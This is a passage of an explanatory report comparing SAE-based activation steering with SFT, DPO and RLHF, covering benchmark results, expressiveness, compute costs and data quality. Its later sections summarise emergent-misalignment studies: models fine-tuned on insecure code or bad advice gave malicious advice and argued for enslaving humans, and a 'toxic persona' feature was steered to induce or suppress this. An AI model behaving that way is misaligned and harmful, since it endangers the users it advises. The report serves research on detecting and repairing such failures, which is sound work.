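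The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B on a mixture of the two versions. Multiple-choice scores are percentages, and a judge model scored the open-ended answers out of 10.

| Language | Multiple choice: unsteered | BiPO | YaPO | Open-ended: unsteered | BiPO | YaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.7 | 39.0 | 50.4 | 6.55 | 6.89 | 6.39 |
| Spanish | 24.8 | 29.2 | 39.3 | 5.57 | 5.89 | 5.85 |
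| Portuguese | 24.1 | 28.9 | 41.7 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 5.62 |
| Arabic | 19.3 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.27 |
| Hindi | 31.0 | 32.3 | 56.8 | 4.24 | 4.46 | 5.21 |

YaPO did better than BiPO on multiple choice in every language, often by a wide margin. On open-ended answers, BiPO did better in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and YaPO's English answers were slightly worse than those produced without steering.

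The comparison may have been unfair to BiPO. In four of the five languages, a simple difference-in-means vector scored higher than BiPO on multiple choice, though it did much worse on open-ended answers. In the examples Bounhar and colleagues show, BiPO's training loss was still above 0.3 after 600 steps, while YaPO's had dropped below 0.1 within 150. More training or different settings might have narrowed the gap between BiPO and YaPO. YaPO's lead did not hold on Gemma 2 9B, tested only in Arabic, where BiPO scored 26.5% on multiple choice and YaPO 25.6%, and a simple average of SAE features did best on open-ended answers.

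Bounhar and colleagues compared YaPO with other steering methods and the unsteered model, but not with DPO, RLHF or any other fine-tuning. Their paired questions do allow a rough comparison with prompting, since a developer can name the country in the prompt.

On multiple-choice questions, YaPO scored higher without the country's name in the prompt than the unsteered model did with it, in all five languages. The averages were 54.1% and 32.7% in Hindi, but only 44.1% and 43.4% in English. On open-ended questions, naming the country worked better than steering in English, Spanish and Portuguese, but worse in Arabic and Hindi. Part of YaPO's multiple-choice gain may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

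Using a vector for one country is also more like steering towards a named concept than improving responses in general. YaPO shows that preference pairs can train useful adjustments to SAE features, but not that one set of adjustments can replace DPO.

### What can a fixed direction express?

Adding the same vector s to an activation h changes the output of a weight matrix W from Wh to

W(h + s) = Wh + Ws

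The extra term, Ws, is constant, whereas a rank-1 LoRA update adds (a · h)b, which varies with the input.

A fixed steering vector can affect prompts differently because language models are nonlinear. Suppose a unit in a later layer outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged. If its input is −3 on one prompt and 1 on another, a vector that adds 2 to both inputs leaves the first output at zero and raises the second from 1 to 3. Steering can thus amplify something the model already represents, while the model's own layers adjust the effect to the prompt.

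New facts are harder to teach by steering. Suppose a developer wants a model to learn that Brellwick, an invented company, has its head office in Lyon. A vector that promotes Lyon would produce the right answer for Brellwick, but it would also push the model towards Lyon on questions about other companies. In a LoRA update, a could respond to the name Brellwick while b promotes Lyon, leaving other questions mostly unaffected. For a thousand invented companies, training can use many such pairs of directions across many layers. A single vector would push the model the same way for all thousand, and the model has no existing link between each name and its city for the vector to strengthen.

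Steering also has trouble when a behaviour has to vary with the input. A direction that encourages refusal will push the model towards refusing both a request for help poisoning someone and a question about which garden plants are poisonous. Steering cannot teach the model to tell these apart, so it can work only if the model already distinguishes them clearly enough that the push makes it refuse only the first.

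DSPA and FSRL avoid the limits of a fixed steering edit by making the edit depend on the input. Steering becomes more like fine-tuning as it responds more freely to the input. Ferrao and colleagues show mathematically that, as long as FSRL's adapter keeps adjusting the same features, its effect on a later weight matrix matches that of a restricted LoRA update whose rank is at most the number of those features. But the adapter still reads only one layer, and it has to learn its rule from data.

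### Fixed vectors in image and video models

The argument about matrices shows what a fixed vector cannot do in one step, but not how much this matters in a whole model. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) measures this in diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or video over many steps. Developers use reinforcement learning to make these models better at, for example, writing requested words on a sign or placing several objects correctly.

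Meral and colleagues took eight models that had been through preference training and tried to reproduce the improvements by adding fixed vectors to the original models. They used ordinary steering vectors, not SAE features, and added them after every block of layers. For SD3.5-M, an image model, the 188 vectors contained about 0.29 million numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA update from reinforcement learning. The vectors varied with the layer and the stage of generation but were the same for every prompt.

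The researchers trained the vectors to match the improved model's predictions, without using the reward. On the six image models, the vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the reward gain. On the two video models, they recovered 89.8% and 111.9%.

The vectors worked even on prompts that the original model usually got wrong. On 146 prompts about composing objects, reinforcement learning had raised the success rate from about 15% to 79%, and the vectors recovered nearly 98% of that gain. The vectors contained nothing about the particular prompt, so the original model must have been able to use them to compose the requested objects.

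In another experiment, Meral and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train only the vectors, starting from zero. This raised both rewards they tried, text accuracy and predicted human preference, slightly more than training a LoRA did. In a separate study, 25 raters liked the steered images about as much as those from the fully trained models.

DreamBooth fine-tunes an image model on example pictures to teach it a particular person or object. For six fictional people, the fixed vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the resemblance that DreamBooth had added. A LoRA with the same number of trainable parameters recovered more, whereas after reinforcement learning a LoRA of that size had shown no clear advantage over the vectors.

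This is consistent with reinforcement learning mostly bringing out abilities a model already has, while DreamBooth has to add something new. The difference is one of degree, though, because the vectors still captured most of each new identity. All eight models had used policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. Meral and colleagues say they did not test preference optimisation, so the result doesn't cover DPO, even for images.

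### Does the result carry over to language models?

One reason for caution is the way a fixed vector produced different effects in SD3.5-M. Meral and colleagues traced most of the gain to attention, the step in which tokens read from one another. The model keeps separate streams of tokens for the text and the image, and each image token divides its attention between them. If m is the share it gives to the text, shifting the keys of all the text tokens by the same vector δ multiplies m/(1 − m) by

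exp(q · δ/√d)

Each token has a vector called a key, and an image token's attention depends on how its query vector, q, compares with those keys. The query has d entries. Suppose that 20% of the attention from each of two image tokens goes to the text. If q · δ/√d is 1 for the first token and −1 for the second, the same shift δ raises the first token's share to about 40% and lowers the second's to about 8%.

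A language model usually has a single stream, so if steering shifted every key by the same amount, all the tokens' attention scores would change equally and their shares of attention would stay the same, leaving aside how the model encodes position. Steering can still affect different prompts differently through the queries and other layers.

The evidence is more direct for tasks whose answers a program can check. Meral and colleagues report that Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors with reinforcement learning on maths problems and matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning. Meral and colleagues also cite Venhoff and colleagues, whose steering vectors closed most of the gap to reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. That method used a classifier to decide where to apply each vector, so the steering as a whole depended on the input.

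The evidence is less favourable to steering for general preferences. In the DSPA study, steering with a fixed dense direction nearly matched DPO on MT-Bench for the smaller Gemma model, but it fell well short on Qwen and lowered AlpacaEval scores on all three models.

Ferrao and colleagues tested fixed vectors more directly by averaging the difference between chosen and rejected responses over 1,000 preference pairs and adding the result to every token in Gemma 2 2B. The best vector from ordinary activations reduced the SimPO loss from 6.99 to 5.64, and the best from SAE features reduced it to 5.39. The input-dependent adapter reached 2.58. With these settings, a model that assigned equal likelihood to both responses in every pair would have a loss of about 5.0, so neither vector did much to make the model favor the better responses.

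Ferrao and colleagues tested only averaged vectors, so their experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that one vector lacks the capacity for general preference training even if an optimiser trains it. In the image study, averaged vectors recovered 21.5% of the gain in text accuracy, while trained ones recovered 94.4%. A fairer test would train fixed vectors at every layer of a language model and compare them with a well-tuned DPO model on the same preference pairs.

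The DreamBooth result also suggests that fixed vectors would struggle to teach a language model new facts, but it doesn't settle the question because it was about learning a face. A lack of knowledge may also explain YaPO's results for Morocco. Gemma 2 2B answered 12.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly when told the country, and YaPO raised this only to 14.0%. For Nepal, it raised the score from 43.7% to 70.4%. The model may have known too little about Moroccan customs for steering to help. But YaPO also helped little with Egypt, where the model started at 43.1%, so a lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

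## What does it cost to set up each method and to revise a behaviour?

Steering takes little compute to set up and revise if somebody has already published a suitable SAE. Training a new SAE can take more compute than hundreds of small fine-tuning runs. A fair comparison therefore has to measure the compute used for setup, for each revision and for running the changed model separately.

### Training an SAE

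Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs for *Gemma Scope*, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. This took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and they saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk (a pebibyte is about 1.1 million gigabytes). Google DeepMind (2024) put the compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. *Gemma Scope 2* covers the Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that this project stored about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much as the first, and trained over a trillion parameters.

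Activations take up far more space than the text that produces them. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the activation for a token of a few letters has 3,584 four-byte numbers, or about 14 kilobytes. Most of the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on eight billion tokens, whose activations take up about 100 tebibytes for a single layer. Lieberum and colleagues still found it at least ten times cheaper, in most cases, to store activations for 10 to 100 days than to recompute them. Storage saved money because they trained several SAEs on the same activations. A developer who needs one SAE and already knows the right training settings could compute the activations during training instead of storing them.

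The compute needed for a whole suite is a poor guide to how much such a developer would need. For an SAE with about 131,000 features, Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 AI chips. At that speed, eight billion tokens take about 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours.

This leaves out the computation needed to produce the activations, which is probably greater. As a rule of thumb, training a network takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and running it takes two. An SAE of this size on Gemma 2 9B has about 0.94 billion weights, so training it takes around 5.6 billion operations per token. Running the language model up to its middle layer takes around 9 billion.

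Other SAEs take less compute to train. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that training an SAE for its language-model experiments took about 24 hours on a single Nvidia A100 GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory. The compute required depends mainly on the size of the model and the dictionary, and on the amount of training text.

A new SAE also needs labels, but these are cheap. The SAEBench procedure shows a labelling model 29 short passages per feature. If this takes 1,000 tokens of input and 50 of output, labelling 131,000 features would cost about $24 at the GPT-4o-mini prices that Wu and colleagues give in AxBench ($0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens). Better labels would cost more, but probably still much less than training the SAE.

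### Finding a feature and setting its strength

Once the developer has an SAE, they have to find a feature to steer with. Searching the labels takes seconds, but checking what the features do takes longer. At six seconds per feature, computing Arad and colleagues' output score would take two minutes for a shortlist of 20. Scoring a whole dictionary would take about 27 hours for 16,384 features and nine days for 131,072, but the developer would need to do so only once, because the scores don't depend on which concept they want to steer.

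To set the steering strength, the model has to generate responses at different strengths and a judge has to evaluate them. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on 10 instructions for each concept, or 140 responses. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions for each feature, or 400 responses. A developer can test a new prompt on 20 instructions with 20 responses, although Goodfire described changing a feature as equally easy.

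Each of the 400 responses needs three ratings. If a rating takes 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens, judging all 400 at the GPT-4o-mini prices above costs only about 16 cents, and judging AxBench's 140 costs about 6 cents. Jørgensen and Hansen report that their entire experiment took less than 24 hours on one node of H100 GPUs for most Stack Exchange forums. Their method keeps up to 50 feature-label pairs, so at that speed a run that kept all 50 would take less than half an hour per pair, including labelling. For some forums, the whole process also ran on an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

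A developer could also test fewer steering strengths, for example five widely spaced ones and then a few around the best. This could miss the range that works, which was narrow in the Eiffel Tower experiment.

### Memory and time for training

Training a model takes more memory than running it, because the optimiser keeps several numbers for every weight it changes. In a common set-up, each trained weight takes about 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for its gradient (how the loss responds to a change in the weight) and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. A frozen weight takes two bytes. The table applies these figures to a model with eight billion weights and assumes that the reward model and the critic are the same size.

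| Method | What has to be in memory | Approximate memory |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | The model and one direction | 16 GB |
| SFT with LoRA | The frozen model and a small trained addition | 16 GB |
| Full SFT | The model in training | 128 GB |
| DPO with LoRA | The frozen model and a small trained addition | 16 GB |
| Full DPO | The model in training and the reference model | 144 GB |
| Full RLHF with PPO | The model in training, the critic, the reward model and the reference model | 288 GB |

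These figures are minimums, because training also has to store activations for each batch, and PPO needs memory for the responses the model is generating. DPO with LoRA doesn't need a second copy of the model, because switching off the LoRA adapter gives back the reference model. Full DPO can also avoid a second copy if the developer computes the reference model's probabilities for the whole dataset in advance. GRPO needs 128 gigabytes less memory than PPO because it has no critic.

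Training a LoRA often takes only slightly more GPU memory than running the model, so LoRA removes most of steering's memory advantage over fine-tuning.

Training time depends mostly on the amount of data. If each of AxBench's 72 fine-tuning examples for a concept has 150 tokens, one pass over the data covers 10,800 tokens. LoRA training takes about four operations per weight per token, because it doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights, so one pass takes about 43,000 operations per weight. The steering sweep generates up to 17,920 tokens at two operations per weight each, or about 36,000 operations per weight. Ten passes of LoRA training would take around 12 times as much arithmetic as the sweep, but on a 9-billion-parameter model either should take a modern GPU only minutes, so steering saves little computing time for a behaviour this narrow.

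Full SFT is harder to repeat for many behaviours because each run trains a separate copy of the whole model. Wu and colleagues ran it on only 20 concepts, citing limited resources.

Preference training usually uses more data. In the DSPA study, the DPO run on Qwen took nearly 48 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour), while building DSPA's table took less than one, not counting the fine-tuning of its SAEs. In RLHF, the language model also has to generate new responses throughout reinforcement learning. This is slow because the model generates tokens one at a time, whereas SFT and DPO can process all the tokens of an existing response at once.

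### The price of data

Each training example in AxBench cost less than $0.00006 to generate, so Wu and colleagues estimate that the 144 examples for one concept cost about $0.008. Judging the steering sweep would cost several times more. Generated data has therefore weakened one of the arguments for steering, at least for behaviours that another model can demonstrate on request.

Human preference labels cost far more. If a labeller earns $20 an hour and takes three minutes to read two responses and choose one, each label costs $1, as much as about 17,000 of AxBench's examples. At this rate, the 5,000 choices that Ziegler and colleagues used to change GPT-2's style would cost at least $5,000, and the 60,000 they used for summaries at least $60,000. Actual prices depend on the task, and labels that require a doctor or a programmer would cost much more.

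Developers often avoid the expense of human labelling by having a model label the preference pairs. Steering methods that learn from preferences, such as DSPA, can need less training but still require labelled pairs.

### What has to be repeated

Revision takes the least work when a developer only wants more or less of the same behaviour. After a sweep of steering strengths, the developer already has responses at 14 or 20 strengths and can pick another setting without generating anything new. With SFT, a milder version of a behaviour usually needs milder examples and another training run. A developer who trained a LoRA can also scale its addition up or down before adding it to the weights, although the training didn't necessarily prepare the model for other settings.

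A new behaviour requires more work. For steering, the developer has to repeat the search and the sweep, and may find that the dictionary has no suitable feature. For SFT, someone has to write or generate new examples and then restart training from a saved copy of the original model.

Revising a behaviour with DPO requires new preference pairs, but these can sometimes be made from the old responses. If a company decides that it wants short answers instead of thorough ones, it can relabel the responses it has and train again. With RLHF, it would have to collect new labels, train a new reward model on them and repeat the reinforcement learning. To change only β, it would repeat just the reinforcement learning. RLVR (reinforcement learning with an automatic check) needs no labels, so the developer edits the checking program instead, but must still repeat the reinforcement learning.

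A model can also be trained once to produce steering vectors on request. In an appendix to AxBench, Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 vectors for about 16,000 concepts, then fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to read a concept's description and output a vector for it. On concepts the system hadn't seen, its vectors scored 0.415 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.466 on the 9-billion-parameter one. Vectors trained separately for each concept scored 0.509 and 0.630 at the same layers, and SAE features scored 0.151 and 0.191. At $0.008 per concept, the data for all 16,000 would cost about $130. Like an SAE, this system takes a lot of work to set up but little for each new concept, and in this test it steered more than twice as well as SAE features.

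### Running the changed model

Steering adds very little computation if it only adds a direction to the model's activations. For a model with eight billion weights and activations of 4,096 numbers, this takes 4,096 additions per token, compared with about 16 billion operations for the model itself.

Setting a feature to a fixed level takes more work, because the program has to compute the current level first. Running the whole SAE on every token, as Jørgensen and Hansen describe, adds about 10% to the computation for a dictionary of 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, and about 1% for one of 16,000. But the edit needs only the chosen feature's level, which the program can compute from one row of the encoder in Gemma Scope's SAEs. Wu and colleagues point out that this shortcut fails for TopK SAEs, which keep only the strongest features on each token and so have to compute all of them to find the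 strongest.

Full SFT, DPO and RLHF add nothing at this stage, and neither does LoRA once its update is merged into the weights. A 100-token prompt adds 100 tokens for the model to process in every conversation, though a server can usually store the result of processing them and reuse it for the next user.

Storage matters more when a company wants many versions of a model. For the ten customer groups in Goodfire's example, ten steering vectors for an eight-billion-parameter model would take about 80 kilobytes. Ten LoRA updates with 20 million weights each would take about 400 megabytes, and ten fully fine-tuned models would take about 160 gigabytes. A server can load one model and switch between vectors or LoRA updates, but it needs a separate copy of the model for each fully fine-tuned version.

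### When does a new SAE pay for itself?

If an SAE costs S GPU-hours to set up, and each revision costs s GPU-hours with steering and t with a rival method, steering becomes cheaper after

n = S / (t − s)

revisions. As an illustration, suppose that the SAE costs 2,000 GPU-hours, a steering revision 1 and a LoRA revision 5. Each revision then saves 4 GPU-hours, and the SAE pays for itself after 500. If a public SAE exists, S is zero and steering is cheaper from the start. The table varies these assumptions, using 48 GPU-hours for DPO, as in the DSPA study, and 24 for a cheap SAE, as in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*.

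| SAE set-up | Steering revision | Rival revision | Revisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 5 (LoRA) | 500 |
| 24 | 1 | 5 (LoRA) | 6 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 48 (DPO) | 43 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 (small LoRA) | Never |
| 0 (public SAE) | 1 | 5 (LoRA) | 1 |

The result depends heavily on the difference between t and s, which may be close to zero for narrow concepts like those in AxBench. The DPO row also assumes that steering can replace DPO, which the DSPA results on Qwen only partly support.

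Engineers' time could change these numbers more than anything else. A day of an engineer's time costs more than a few GPU-hours, whether it is spent assembling examples or trying features that don't work. None of the steering studies described so far timed developers on both tasks, which would be the most direct test of Goodfire's claim.

### Testing each revision

Whatever the method, a developer has to check the model again after every change, including a change to the prompt. The responses from a steering sweep cover part of this check, since they show whether the behaviour appears and whether the text is still fluent. The developer needs separate tests to find out whether the model has become worse at arithmetic or more willing to help with a crime.

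Testing takes about the same amount of compute for every method, so it doesn't change how many revisions are needed before an SAE saves as much compute as it took to set up. But it does reduce the percentage saved on each revision. In the example above, steering cuts a revision from 5 GPU-hours to 1, a saving of 80%. If testing takes another 10 GPU-hours, the totals are 15 and 11, and the saving drops to 27%. A company that runs many safety tests might barely notice the difference.

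### Access and new model versions

Unlike hosted fine-tuning, steering requires access to the model's activations. A developer can get this access by running an open model, or use a service whose operator edits the activations, such as Goodfire's, which is now deprecated.

Even an open model may lack the labelled SAEs a developer needs. Gemma Scope included SAEs for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, but Wu and colleagues could not find published labels for them, so AxBench tested nothing larger than the 9-billion-parameter version. Coverage is better for Gemma 3, because Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs for every layer of five model sizes, in both the base and chat versions.

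An SAE can often still be used after the model it was made for is trained further. Lieberum and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to reconstruct the chat version's activations on 1,024 of its own responses. Replacing the real activations with these reconstructions harmed the model's predictions only slightly more than using reconstructions from SAEs trained on the chat version. The base SAEs did less well on a stricter measure, the share of the activations' variance they failed to reproduce. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how much the model uses its existing features, while adding some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. A developer who wants to adjust a chatbot's tone might need those chat-specific features.

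McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, made SAEs for the Gemma 3 chat models by training the base models' SAEs further on the chat models' responses to real user prompts. They report that this was faster than starting from scratch, but acknowledge that a full suite of SAEs still takes more resources than ordinary steering vectors.

Moving to a new generation of models is a bigger problem for steering, because the developer has to find the features again and repeat every sweep. The new model's activations may have a different number of dimensions, in which case the old directions can't be used. Google trained a new suite of sparse autoencoders when it moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. Fine-tuned weights don't carry over either, but the training data do, so the move takes about as much work as one more training run. A prompt may need no changes, but it still needs testing.

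Steering vectors might be easier to move between models than this suggests. Wu and colleagues learned a simple conversion between the ReFT-r1 vectors of Gemma 2 2B and those of Gemma 2 9B. Vectors converted from the 2B model scored 0.541 on the 9B model, compared with 0.630 for vectors trained there. In the other direction, converted vectors scored 0.444, compared with 0.509 for vectors trained on the 2B model. But both models belong to the same family, and the researchers learned the conversion from thousands of concepts for which they already had vectors on both. A developer moving to a new model would first have to train a similar set of vectors on it.

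Developers who rely on free SAEs also depend on someone continuing to make them. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the Google DeepMind team behind both Gemma Scope suites has deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs.

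## How much does each method depend on good data?

Goodfire's "zero data" slogan is true only in the sense that SAE steering needs no examples of the wanted behaviour. It still needs text to train the SAE, labels for the SAE's features and test prompts to set the steering strength. Poor data at any of these stages can make steering fail. SFT and preference training need data about the behaviour itself, and faults in that data can affect how the model behaves on unrelated subjects.

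### The text behind the dictionary

An SAE can miss a concept even when the concept appears in its training text. Training lowers the average loss over all tokens, so a feature that helps on few tokens contributes little. Suppose a feature for a common concept lowers the loss by 1 on one token in a thousand, while a feature for a rare disease lowers it by 10 on one token in ten million. The common feature lowers the average loss by 0.001 and the rare one by 0.000001. If the dictionary has room for only one, training will favour the common concept. A developer who wants the rare disease may then find only a broad feature for illness.

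Chance also affects which features an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a partner in another, once by comparing encoder weights and once by comparing decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both comparisons chose the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

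By this measure, two SAEs with about 33,000 features on Pythia-160M, a small open model, shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Features that rarely fired were the least likely to recur, but many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. For example, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in the second SAE fired on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A developer looking for the legal feature might therefore find it with one seed and miss it with another. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so the many steering results that rely on Gemma Scope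 don't show how much a different seed would change them.

These figures don't show that most SAE features are useless for steering. Paulo and Belrose didn't test steering, and they mainly studied the outputs of feedforward layers, whereas most steering edits the residual stream. Two SAEs may also divide the same concept into different features that a developer could use equally well.

More training text makes the features more reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million, using four designs and three models. The smaller amounts were often enough to reconstruct activations almost as well. But on Gemma 2 2B, a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared only 2% of its features with the 500-million-token version, by the same test Paulo and Belrose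 used. The share rose to 17% with 25 million tokens and 29% with 50 million. For the simpler design described earlier, which penalizes total feature levels, it rose from 28% to 47%.

Even a second SAE trained on all 500 million tokens would probably not have matched the first completely, because the seed also affects the result. The 29% match may therefore be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

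### Labels and test prompts

Training SAEs on more text did not reliably make their features easier to label. Ghosh and colleagues used the same kind of labelling test as SAEBench and found that SAEs trained on less text scored higher in several settings. Choosing activations for variety instead of at random improved the labelling score in 79% of comparisons, but it made reconstruction worse, partly because it favoured unusually long activation vectors. Developers who want clearly labelled features may therefore need different training data from those who want accurate reconstruction.

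Labels from people can help, as Jørgensen and Hansen's Stack Exchange tags did, but the developer then needs to collect labelled text. With automatic labels, the developer has to expect many failures. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for features that would make a model malicious. From the features whose activity had changed most after harmful training, they used automatic labels to choose about 30 candidates for each of four open models. Only 20% of the candidates worked.

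The labels still made the search much more efficient. On Gemma 2 9B, the chosen features produced malicious answers 4.63% of the time on average, with each feature at its best usable strength. Random features from the same starting group averaged 0.06%.

Choosing a steering strength requires test prompts, and a small or unrepresentative set can lead to the wrong choice. Vetter and colleagues used eight questions with 30 responses each. They chose the strength that gave the most malicious answers while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%, and reported the result at that strength. This favours strengths that scored well by chance. If five strengths all had a true rate of 30%, random variation in 240 responses would make the highest measured rate about 3 percentage points too high on average. AxBench avoided this by choosing the strength on some instructions and scoring it on others.

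Held-out prompts help only if some of them resemble the questions users will ask, because the best steering strength can depend on the question, as it did for the Eiffel Tower model.

### What a model learns from examples

In SFT, anything that helps the model predict the example responses lowers the loss, whether or not the developer meant to teach it. If the examples are meant to teach politeness but all happen to be long, the model can also learn to ramble. Adding short polite examples would help, but the developer first has to notice the pattern.

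In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o learned something much worse than rambling when they fine-tuned it on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with insecure code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the code had flaws such as letting attackers insert their own database commands, and that the responses didn't mention them.

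Betley and colleagues then asked the model open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code. Roughly 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The misaligned answers included malicious advice and arguments for enslaving humans. The team called this emergent misalignment, because training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced bad behaviour in general.

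In their test, a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so writing nonsense doesn't raise a model's misalignment rate.

Betley and colleagues also had a control set of 6,000 secure answers. If fine-tuning on any code damaged the model's values, secure code should damage them too. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with responses they generated themselves. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code but not after fine-tuning on secure code.

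They found the same effect with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. When a model trained on incorrect car advice was asked for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This is worrying because a person checking the data is less likely to catch subtle errors.

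Even a partly bad dataset could cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect responses in datasets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code it took 75%. These figures come from one test of GPT-4o, so they don't establish a safe level of bad data.

Reinforcement learning with a faulty reward could produce the same effect without bad example responses. The researchers trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, and the model became misaligned on unrelated questions.

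### Why would bad code make a model malicious?

A model could learn at least two things from the insecure-code dataset: to write insecure code when asked for code, or to act like someone who wants to cause harm. Both make the training responses more likely, but only the second affects a conversation about money. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents malicious characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning strengthens these representations because this lowers the loss.

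Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that changing how the optimiser runs did not avoid the problem. In most cases, models became more misaligned as their loss on the training data fell. The researchers also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, which control the size of each weight update. None produced a model that learned the advice equally well but was meaningfully less misaligned.

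The fine-tuning method sometimes matters, however. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code, and the model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with LoRA at low ranks and 0.3% of the time with full SFT. They argue that a small update has to rely on a broad change the model can make easily, while full SFT has enough freedom to learn the narrow coding habit. But full SFT on openly harmful medical advice led to misaligned answers more than 20% of the time, so it does not reliably prevent misalignment. These results come from one family of models, and some of the experiments used only one training run.

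Drake and Eberstadt also tried inoculation, which adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. The model can then learn to write insecure code because the prompt asks for it, so its general character has less need to change. Inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero. But the developer has to know what is wrong with the data, and a developer who knows that could often fix or remove the bad examples instead.

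Most of the datasets in these studies came from language models, so it is unclear whether human-written text has the same effect. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features linked to misalignment. Many were stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model had generated from the same material did.

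Zhang and colleagues got a different result when they trained models on human answers to chemistry questions. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers made models broadly misaligned, and the downvoted ones had a stronger effect. The question-and-answer format may explain why the result differs from the one for web documents, since it trains the model directly on how to respond to a user. The effect of the upvoted answers is harder to explain, and it suggests that choosing responses people rate highly does not always prevent misalignment.

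### Steering the effect and training it away

Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million features to look for the cause of the misalignment inside GPT-4o. They compared each feature's average activity before and after the harmful fine-tuning, on 44 prompts likely to reveal misalignment, and picked the 1,000 features that looked most relevant. They steered with each of these and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

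The strongest feature, "toxic persona", fired on speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona without its usual rules. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

The SAE needed no examples of malicious behaviour, but the search relied on them. Without the bad datasets, the researchers would have had no misaligned models to compare with the original. A developer facing an unfamiliar problem might be unable to make such a comparison.

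Wang and colleagues also repaired the insecure-code model by fine-tuning it again. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. They report using 120 examples in one place and 200 in another, but 35 steps of four examples would total 140. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps reduced misalignment to 0.5%, even though training on insecure code had caused it.

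The model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the health advice did not fully undo the original training. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

The paper's main text reports the steering and repair results separately, so it doesn't show which would work better for the same loss of coherence or general ability. But a developer with about a hundred good examples would have little practical reason to train an SAE just to fix this problem.

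Steering was less consistent in open models. Vetter and colleagues reduced misalignment in Gemma 2 9B to about 1% by turning down one feature. But in both Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, the feature that best caused misalignment in a normal model failed to remove it across the models trained on medical, legal and security data. Developers therefore have to test a feature on the model they plan to steer and in the direction they plan to steer it.

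The SAE was more useful for warning of bad data. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model gave no misaligned answers in their test at that level. A developer could use this signal to decide when to inspect a dataset that appears harmless from the model's behaviour.

### Noise in preference labels

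Preference training has the further problem that people disagree about which response is better. InstructGPT's labellers agreed on about 73% of pairs. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer, each labeller finds it with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

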